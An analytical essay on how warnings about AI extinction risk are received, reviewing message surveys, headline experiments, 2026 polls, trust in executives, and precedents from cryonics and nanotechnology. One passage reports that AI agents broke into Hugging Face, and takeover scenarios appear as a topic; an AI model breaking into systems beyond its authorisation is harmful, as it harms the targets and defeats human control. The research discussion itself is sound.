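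Campaigners can be blunter than saying that AI might kill everyone. One participant argued that those who don't denounce AI developers as evil will look as though they don't believe their own warnings. The discussion then turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. A man who had worked on safety at OpenAI and pre-ordered Soares's book said such comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people who made them. He had been willing to hear that his work was dangerous, so this kind of bluntness risked driving away a listener whom the warning itself had not.

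### The argument for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe, but advise campaigners to talk about something else. They start from polls in which most people favour strong regulation of AI when asked, yet rank AI well below problems such as war, unemployment and climate change. When the public cares little about an issue, politicians can safely listen to lobbyists instead. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want to move AI up the public's list of priorities, and they think talk of extinction has failed to do this.

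They suggest three psychological reasons:

- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make them cling more tightly to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying. A story about AI that improves itself faster and faster therefore feels unrealistic.
- People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

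Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects explain reactions to AI. The first effect is also hard to reconcile with their own examples. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although it reminded its viewers of death throughout. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered another story about death, the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Both examples suggest that extinction by AI fails to move people because they can't picture it, and a speaker can help them picture it while still talking about extinction.

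### What 1,063 Americans chose

To test their advice, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

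Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, while respondents tended to reject those about inequality and mental health. Existential risk had the lowest average, but it ranked fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups, so the paper's summary overstates the result in calling it the worst theme in every demographic group.

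Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average a lot. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, which means that respondents chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better, though probably not well enough to overtake jobs.

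The method also measures only relative strength. Respondents had to pick the strongest and weakest of four messages, even if they found all four convincing or all four silly. So the results show that extinction moved people less than jobs did, but not whether it moved them at all. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The best-scoring message might therefore produce fewer petitions than the survey suggests.

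The authors work for advocacy and policy groups. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which had already published research on how to engage the public about AI. The others are at the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had reason to hope their approach would win, but they share the fear of extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look weak.

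The larger limitation for the question of credibility is that nobody asked respondents whom they trusted. People can believe a warning and still not act on it, as when a doctor tells them to exercise. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can worry about AI and still rank two other issues higher. Even so, the poll suggests that campaigners could persuade many more people that the danger is real without getting them to do much about it.

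### Whether one concern leads to the other

Campaigning on familiar harms can disappoint too, since it doesn't automatically bring in recruits. A commenter on Soares's essay had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that protests against the development of more powerful AI. The commenter had hoped that people who joined for any reason would later come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to share the moral reasons. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The commenter now wanted PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it did. This is one person's experience, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test copyright as a theme, so it doesn't contradict their results.

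A successful campaign about familiar harms could also lead to the wrong laws. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could produce mandatory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Soares agrees that the problems overlap a little, but thinks the world is extremely unlikely to arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence without addressing it directly.

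This part of the dispute depends on how bad you think the danger is. Someone who thinks careful companies could build superintelligence safely may get most of what she wants from audits and liability, and she can campaign for them honestly by talking about the harm chatbots do to teenagers. Soares thinks that if any company builds superintelligence, everyone will die. An audit law would do little to reassure him, and if he campaigned for one without mentioning that belief, he would be guilty of the kind of evasion he warns against.

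### Tests from 2026

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that direct references to advanced AI did not put most people off. Of those voters, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% wanted companies to hold off on building smarter-than-human AI. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, so the true figures may be lower. Support for government oversight also varied with the wording of the question, from 78% down to 59%, and was lowest when the question concerned national-security testing of the most capable models.

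Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a test that summer of scripts that began with familiar present-day problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to catastrophic risks. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in late July, the script justified concern about catastrophe by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, which weakens the case for Soares's advice to cite the heads of AI companies as authorities.

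Before the second round, in August, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. The researchers also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious thought that the films gave people a familiar point of reference, whereas supporters of restraint would expect such comparisons to discredit the warning.

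The researchers changed several parts of the script at once, so they can't be sure that the incident made the difference. They also don't report how many people took part or who paid for the work. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including an emergency off switch and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction.

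But the second script covered both subjects, which suggests that she doesn't have to choose between them. It opened with the harms that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about, then warned, as Soares would want, that AI by itself could threaten humanity. PauseAI did something similar when it protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments the company had made at a summit in Seoul. The broken commitments gave the protesters a current complaint that was easy to understand, and they explained in their signs and speeches that they cared about it because they feared extinction.

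## How the public reacts to warnings about superintelligence

Supporters of restraint expect people to dismiss warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, while many critics expect people to believe the warnings and forget about the harms AI does now. The same person is unlikely to do both. Experiments and polls give some idea of how common each reaction is, but much less idea of what people think of whoever gave the warning.

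### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument by showing people news about AI and then asking what they expected from AI. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about harms AI already does, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

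The experiment ran three times in 2024, each time with new participants and hypotheses registered in advance. It recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In February, participants rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a given outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be rating both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within the next ten years and what its impact would be if it happened. In June they used all three measures.

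The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. When the June participants used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, but this result could more easily have been due to chance. These effects are small, but they count against the idea that most people dismiss such warnings.

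If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should make people less concerned about present harms. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings. The figure in brackets is the p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of the 69 would seem confirmed by chance alone.

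| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold, so the result still deserves some weight, but it did not recur in the larger June study. A rough calculation from the June figures puts the true effect on perceived impact between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely among Americans. Half the participants in the May study were British and none in the June study were, so the headlines may still have lowered perceived impact in Britain.

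The clearest result in the table, from February, is that people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more, not less, capable of causing present harms. Perhaps any alarming news about AI makes people more suspicious of AI in general. The control group read nothing, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading any bad news.

In June, participants thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They also expected both to have about the same impact if they happened, even though extinction would be far worse than biased software. Many may have rated both near the top of the scale, or not thought hard about what extinction means.

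Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and showed them the headlines only once. People who see such stories every week for years might react differently. The distraction argument is also partly about legislators and funders, who must choose between problems, while survey respondents can rate every danger as serious. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

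None of the 19 outcomes measured trust in the people who give the warnings, which is the main gap in this evidence on credibility. A reader may become more afraid of AI because she trusts The New York Times, whose style ChatGPT was imitating, and have no opinion of the scientists in the story.

### Searches and grants after the alarm of 2023

In spring 2023, Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Late that year, an AI governance analyst looked for signs that the spring's alarm had drawn attention or money away from AI's present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" had all increased, as had searches for several critics of the extinction warnings, but searches for autonomous weapons had fallen.

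ChatGPT had made people more curious about everything to do with AI, which could have hidden a distraction effect. The analyst therefore used a statistical model to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, the model predicted that searches about copyright would fall by about 0.3 standard deviations and those about AI ethics by about 0.1. It predicted that searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, would rise by about 0.3. For most other topics, the effect was too close to zero to tell its direction. Interest in extinction may therefore have drawn a little attention away from copyright, even though more people were searching for copyright than before.

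Grants are better evidence about resources than searches are. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

The British government's AI Safety Summit that month fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions of risk were related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The analyst thought this was weak evidence, because an international meeting is a sensible place to discuss dangers that no country can deal with alone.

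This evidence is not conclusive. Other events could have affected both kinds of search, and because foundations may take months to decide on a grant, some of the money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. The analyst also admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who study present harms. But the leading organisations working on present harms did not have trouble raising money, as they should have if the warnings had quickly left that work short of funds.

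### An audience at Harvard

A public talk gives people more time to judge a speaker than a headline does. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the claim that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

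Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The typical answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people did not change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and the other eight did not change it. Ten people are too few to show that experts react badly to such talks, but it would matter a great deal if they did, because newcomers may later ask an expert whether the speaker was serious.

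This is some evidence that a blunt warning can persuade people who hear it at length. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its typical estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study also had no control group that heard a milder talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who was also an author of the study.

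People who left unconvinced may also be missing from the results, since someone who decided early on that Soares was a crank would have had little reason to stay and fill in his questionnaire. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but only 89 of those also completed the second, so Kestin and Soares could compare answers for only about half the audience.

The audience was also asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed with it, and afterwards 96% did. When a pollster put the same statement to 1,001 American voters in 2023, 70% agreed. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates asked in 2024, only about 40% agreed. A speaker who judged public opinion by her own audiences would therefore overestimate her support, and even two audiences at the same university can differ widely.

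### How many people are afraid

By autumn 2026, Americans had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down. Pollsters repeatedly asked them whether AI might destroy humanity, and got very different answers depending on how they asked.

The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This statement is easy to accept, because even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be somewhat concerned about it.

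The polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought this was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could report that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk, or that 37% see at least a significant one. The second figure is close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" of human extinction in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

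About a third of Americans seem to take the danger of extinction by AI very seriously, and roughly another third are uneasy about it, so the worry is far from fringe. But the ABC poll also found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had ranked the dangers in the same order two years earlier. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves.

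A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) shows how these fears can coexist. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. The film didn't make the danger seem silly to him, but he saw nothing he could do about it.

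Critch and Krueger feared that opinions about AI risk would divide along party lines. This has begun to happen, though far less than with climate change. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 2,140 adults by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Still, majorities in both parties held this view, and similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

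Few polls mention superintelligence by name. A few days before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted companies to hold off, which is a weaker position because someone can want a delay without wanting a ban.

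It is hard to tell how much of this fear the warnings caused. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, but a poll of 1,277 people can easily be off by that much. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. The month of warnings doesn't seem to have changed people's general opinion of AI much, though it may have changed their views on extinction. Even if it did, the warnings came just after a real break-in by AI agents, which could have frightened people on its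 own.

### Trust in the people who warn

People can believe a warning without trusting whoever gives it. In the Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were concerned about human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of those leaders were among the most prominent people giving such warnings. A person might reason that a product is probably dangerous if even the man selling it says so, and still not believe his promise to be careful.

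A survey of young Americans shows no obvious sign that warning of catastrophe helps or hurts trust in an executive. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted particular executives to act responsibly on AI, and Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* gives the results. About 76% distrusted Amodei, who had often warned that AI could be catastrophic, but 74% also distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google, who is much less known for such warnings. About 70% distrusted Altman and Musk, who had both spoken of extinction, and the same share distrusted Mark Zuckerberg, who was not known for doing so. The most distrusted executive, at 81%, was Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armies and police forces.

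The survey results also don't show how many respondents were unfamiliar with the person they were rating. 35% of respondents trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft and 65% distrusted him, which adds up to 100%, but some people in their twenties must not have known who he was. They may have distrusted him simply because he ran a technology company. The survey also took place in August, before Amodei called for a slowdown.

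Distrust of executives may not extend to academics who give the same warning, since they have no product to sell. The closest comparison comes from climate science. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017), about 1,200 Americans each read one of six randomly assigned statements by a climate scientist. The mildest only gave information, and the strongest called for particular policies. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the statements.

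At least in this experiment, a scientist could lose some of his own credibility without any measurable loss to his field. This result matters most here because supporters of restraint fear that one researcher's dramatic statement will reduce trust in her colleagues. The nuclear result suggests that what a scientist proposes can matter more than whether he proposes anything. An AI researcher might therefore lose more trust by demanding a worldwide ban on superintelligence than by asking for safety tests, even if she describes the danger in the same words.

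But differences between climate change and superintelligence limit the comparison. Most of the American participants had heard of climate change long before the study, and climate scientists largely agree that it is real and that people cause it. An AI researcher who predicts extinction makes a far stranger claim, on which her colleagues disagree, so people may trust her less even before she recommends any policy. Reactions to a single statement also can't show what happens to a field when its members repeat a warning for twenty years.

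A more direct test would show people the same computer scientist warning about extinction, warning about biased hiring software, or giving no particular warning, and then ask how much they trust her and other AI researchers. It would also need to include people who know something about AI. At Harvard, a warning of extinction persuaded some newcomers, but the few experts in the room did not give Soares similar encouragement.

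## Whether scientists turn away from a subject that is popularised early

If computer scientists have already dismissed superintelligence, a frightening talk about it may achieve little, however well the audience receives it. Supporters of restraint fear that researchers who first meet the idea in films and bestsellers will assume there are no better arguments for it.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, identified two fields where early popularisation may have turned scientists away. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he noted that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had grown especially slowly. In both, early advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the nearest established scientists (cryobiologists and chemists, respectively). Those scientists then tried to keep the advocates out.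 Muehlhauser thought they resented seeing ideas with no convincing evidence get more attention than their own work. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought the advocates a lot of money.

Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" that any of this made much difference, and both fields may have grown slowly simply because their central claims were doubtful. He also chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016, so they don't show how often early publicity harms a field. They seem to be at most a tentative reason to publish AI risk work in journals before promoting it on television.

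### Cryonics

Cryonicists store people at very low temperatures after death, hoping that future doctors can revive them. Companies such as Alcor had frozen only about 250 people by 2017. Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991) is the most detailed account of the quarrel between cryonicists and cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue. Darwin, a prominent cryonicist, warned readers that he was one of the "generals" on one side. Muehlhauser's examples of hostility closely match Darwin's, and he recommended Darwin's essay above anything else on cryonics, so we can't treat the two accounts as independent.

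Even by Darwin's partisan account, scientists did not recoil from cryonics as soon as it became popular. Robert Ettinger published *The Prospect of Immortality*, the book that launched cryonics, in 1964. Cryobiologists were divided about it, and some accepted research money from cryonicists. In July 1968, when the Cryonics Society of New York had to freeze its first patient at short notice, it telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave friendly practical advice. Rowe later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics, often saying that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow. Five cryobiologists were still on a cryonics advisory council in March 1969. Within about a year, according to Darwin, colleagues had pressed all of them to resign.

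Publicity alone doesn't explain this delay. The freezing of a Californian, James Bedford, was front-page news in January 1967 (McCray, *California Dreamin'*), and Rowe was still helping cryonicists eighteen months later. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists they would have no quarrel with them if they stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. In 1986 Peter Mazur, a director of the Society for Cryobiology, explained to the society's lawyer why it wanted to keep "body-freezers" out. He thought their approach had no scientific validity, worried about the media attention, objected that they charged their clients, and feared for the careers of legitimate cryobiologists. Only some of these complaints would apply to someone who merely talks about superintelligence.

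The society's members voted overwhelmingly in 1982 for a rule that let its board refuse membership to or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". In 1985 the board refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists, although the research was about cooling dogs, not cryonics. According to the minutes Darwin quotes, the board thought publication would be "detrimental to the Society".

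The rule and the minutes are good evidence of hostility, but some of Darwin's other claims are weaker. An unnamed manager told him that the society's president had threatened a boycott to stop a manufacturer from selling storage vessels to cryonicists. Armand Karow, a cryobiologist who had taken cryonicists' money, believed that taking it had kept him off the editorial board of the society's journal. He may have been right, but people often don't know why they were passed over for a post.

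One unnamed cryobiologist blamed the 1982 rule on a talk that Darwin had given at the society's meeting the year before. A session chairman had invited him, and about fifteen people stayed to watch his slides of the procedure. Rumours then spread that he had shown heads being cut off, and officers of the society asked what would have happened if a reporter had been there. They were plainly afraid of being publicly associated with cryonics, as supporters of restraint would expect. But if the cryobiologist was right, a technical talk to a small group of specialists did more damage than years of newspaper stories.

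Darwin and Muehlhauser also disagree about whether cryonicists helped cause the hostility by disparaging cryobiologists. Muehlhauser thought they did. Darwin says cryonicists' remarks were mild and defensive until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only after years of attacks. If so, the disparagement was a result of the hostility, but Darwin is not a neutral source on how cryonicists behaved. In the same essay, he calls cryobiology "drab" and says that most cryobiologists don't want cryonics to work.

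The society removed its rule in December 2017. In 2018 it said that people were free to decide what happened to their bodies, but it called cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science". The cryonicists' magazine, Cryonics (2018), announced that the society was "No Longer Openly Hostile". The scientists had stopped fighting cryonics even though nobody had revived a frozen person in the meantime and they still did not believe in it.

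Scientists' doubts about cryonics may have been reasonable all along. In *The case for cryonics*, published in a medical ethics journal, the philosopher Moen (2015) defends the practice yet claims only a small but "non-negligible" chance that it is technically feasible. A scientist who agreed with this sympathetic estimate could still decide to work on something else, even if cryonics had never been publicised.

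### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's career fits Muehlhauser's pattern only loosely. He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything by putting molecules together in exactly the right position. He described the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. But according to McCray, his early writing was "short on specific scientific details", and he did not do traditional laboratory research. He finished his doctorate in 1991 and published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. By then magazines and newspapers had covered him enthusiastically for several years, and other scientists were sharply divided about him. The scientists and officials who planned America's National Nanotechnology Initiative in the late 1990s largely ignored his work.

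Critics often mentioned the lack of experiments. Salon (2003) quoted Mark Modzelewski, co-founder of a nanotechnology business association, as saying that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, ran conferences and gave out prizes but had done no hard research on whether assemblers were possible. Drexler couldn't build an assembler with the tools of the time, so he and his supporters relied on calculations and computer models. People who study superintelligence have a similar problem, because they can't run experiments on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

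Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996. The two exchanged open letters in 2003, which Baum (2003) introduced for a chemistry magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, which would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and he compared them to the enzymes in living cells.

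Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, where they can't make steel or silicon. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and that engineers could choose reactions for which correct positioning was enough. Smalley doubted that more than a handful of such reactions existed. He wrote that simply pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction you don't want, and concluded that Drexler was living in "a pretend world".

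Smalley's first objection seems to have missed what Drexler was proposing, but the later ones were about real chemistry, and a chemist could have raised them even if Drexler had never written a bestseller. Drexler's supporters weren't persuaded. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. It also claimed that politicians in Washington had Drexler's vision in mind when they voted money for nanotechnology. If so, he helped to attract that money, most of which went to other people.

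Smalley also objected because he believed that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. He had written that people should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" frighten them away. Drexler had warned since 1986 that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. He told Smalley that trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility would fail and would expose Smalley's colleagues to a "destructive backlash". The AAAI panel took a similar risk in 2009 when it suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

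Yet Smalley also thanked Drexler. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991, and wrote that it was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". The popular book had drawn in a future Nobel laureate who became Drexler's most prominent opponent. It seems to have helped nanotechnology but harmed Drexler's standing among the people who came to dominate the field. A bestseller about superintelligence might likewise interest computer scientists in the subject while lowering their opinion of its author.

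The quarrel between Drexler and Smalley also gives a misleading picture of scientific opinion. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, found that editors and writers at science magazines had recruited them to represent two opposite views, when there was a complicated set of uncertainties. An editor looking for opposite views would have had no reason to recruit a chemist who thought that some of Drexler's reactions might work, but not for fifty years.

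### Outsiders who did better

Other fields did well despite annoying their neighbours or relying on publicity. Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. American doctors had long been the authorities on medical ethics but took little interest in teaching or debating it. From the 1960s onwards, difficult questions arose from new treatments such as heart transplants and from scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left men's syphilis untreated. Philosophers and theologians began to specialise in these questions. Many doctors disliked being lectured by people with no medical training, but courts and government commissions needed advice, and the newcomers were ready to give it. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did.

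People who work on AI risk might succeed in the same way, by advising governments that can't wait for AI researchers to agree. But the bioethicists had the advantage of not having to persuade hospitals that heart transplants were possible.

The modern animal welfare movement owes much to popular books. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) sold millions of copies. A colleague of Muehlhauser's at Open Philanthropy asked about 40 leaders of the movement what had first drawn them in, and more than half mentioned the book. But a campaign to ban small cages doesn't need the approval of most animal scientists. AI risk work is partly a campaign and partly a technical field that needs to recruit AI researchers, so a popular book could help the campaign but hinder recruitment.

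The physicist Gerard O'Neill may be a closer comparison. *The New York Times* put his plans for space colonies on its front page in 1974. The next summer, Stanford University and NASA invited him back to study the idea with about thirty scientists, engineers and students. O'Neill was a Princeton professor and had worked out the engineering in detail. Drexler, his former assistant, was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and did not yet have a doctorate when he published *Engines of Creation*. The contrast suggests that a speaker's standing and detailed technical work can offset the effects of publicity, though the two proposals also differed in other ways. Scientists' interest didn't make O'Neill's predictions correct, as nobody has built his colonies either.

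### What changed after 2009

In AI, many scientists who had distrusted the outsiders' warnings later came closer to their view. Bart Selman recalled the AAAI panel's distrust in his slides and attributed the change to faster progress. He wrote that progress appeared to have sped up dramatically, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear.

AI researchers had spent decades on reasoning and planning methods that worked only if someone else described the machine's surroundings to it. A planning program could work out how to fetch a cup if a person told it where the cup was, but a robot couldn't find the cup. Selman said that Stanley, a driverless car, drove "blind" in 2005. Once machines could turn a camera's picture into a usable description, all the older methods became more useful at once.

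Selman also said that researchers had been surprised. The main ideas behind neural networks, programs that learn from examples, dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. The networks turned out to need far more data and computing power. A scientist who had been wrong about neural networks might reasonably have become less confident that other things were impossible.

Selman did not list the warnings among his reasons. He may not have wanted to credit outsiders, but he had little obvious motive to invent the technical surprise, and it would have changed many people's minds without any campaign. AI differs greatly from the two precedents in this respect. Cryonicists never revived anybody and Drexler never built an assembler, so sceptical scientists had no comparable surprise to make them reconsider.

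Still, the earlier talk may have influenced how researchers responded to their new worries. One of Selman's proposals was "Friendly AI by design", which he attributed to Stuart Russell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the outsiders who had warned about AI, had already been calling for "friendly AI" for years. The outsiders had named the problem and started to work on it before progress in AI gave researchers a reason to worry.

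Not all researchers who changed their minds joined the campaigners. Selman saw no consensus about what to do. He thought his colleagues might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because facial recognition, for example, also has harmless uses. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, which he called a source of "interesting research opportunities". Scientists can accept an invitation to do interesting research much more easily than an accusation that their work endangers everyone.

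### Famous supporters and expert ones

Scott Alexander recalled that when he first became interested in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back once someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, people objected instead that no real AI expert took the danger seriously. The famous supporters had evidently made the subject harder to ridicule, but they hadn't settled whether people who knew how AI worked should believe them.

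Alexander replied with a list of such people in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post on his former blog, *Slate Star Codex*. He named Alan Turing, I. J. Good and ten living researchers who had done distinguished work in AI. The ten included Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook; Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on machines that learn by trial and error; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

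Alexander included only people who had made several strong statements about a singularity in the near future, an extreme risk from superintelligence, or both, so they did not all share the same worry. The roboticist Hans Moravec qualified although he welcomed the prospect that machines would surpass us and considered them our "evolutionary heirs". David McAllester, who had chaired the AAAI panel's group on long-term control, was not a convert, since he already believed in the singularity in 2009.

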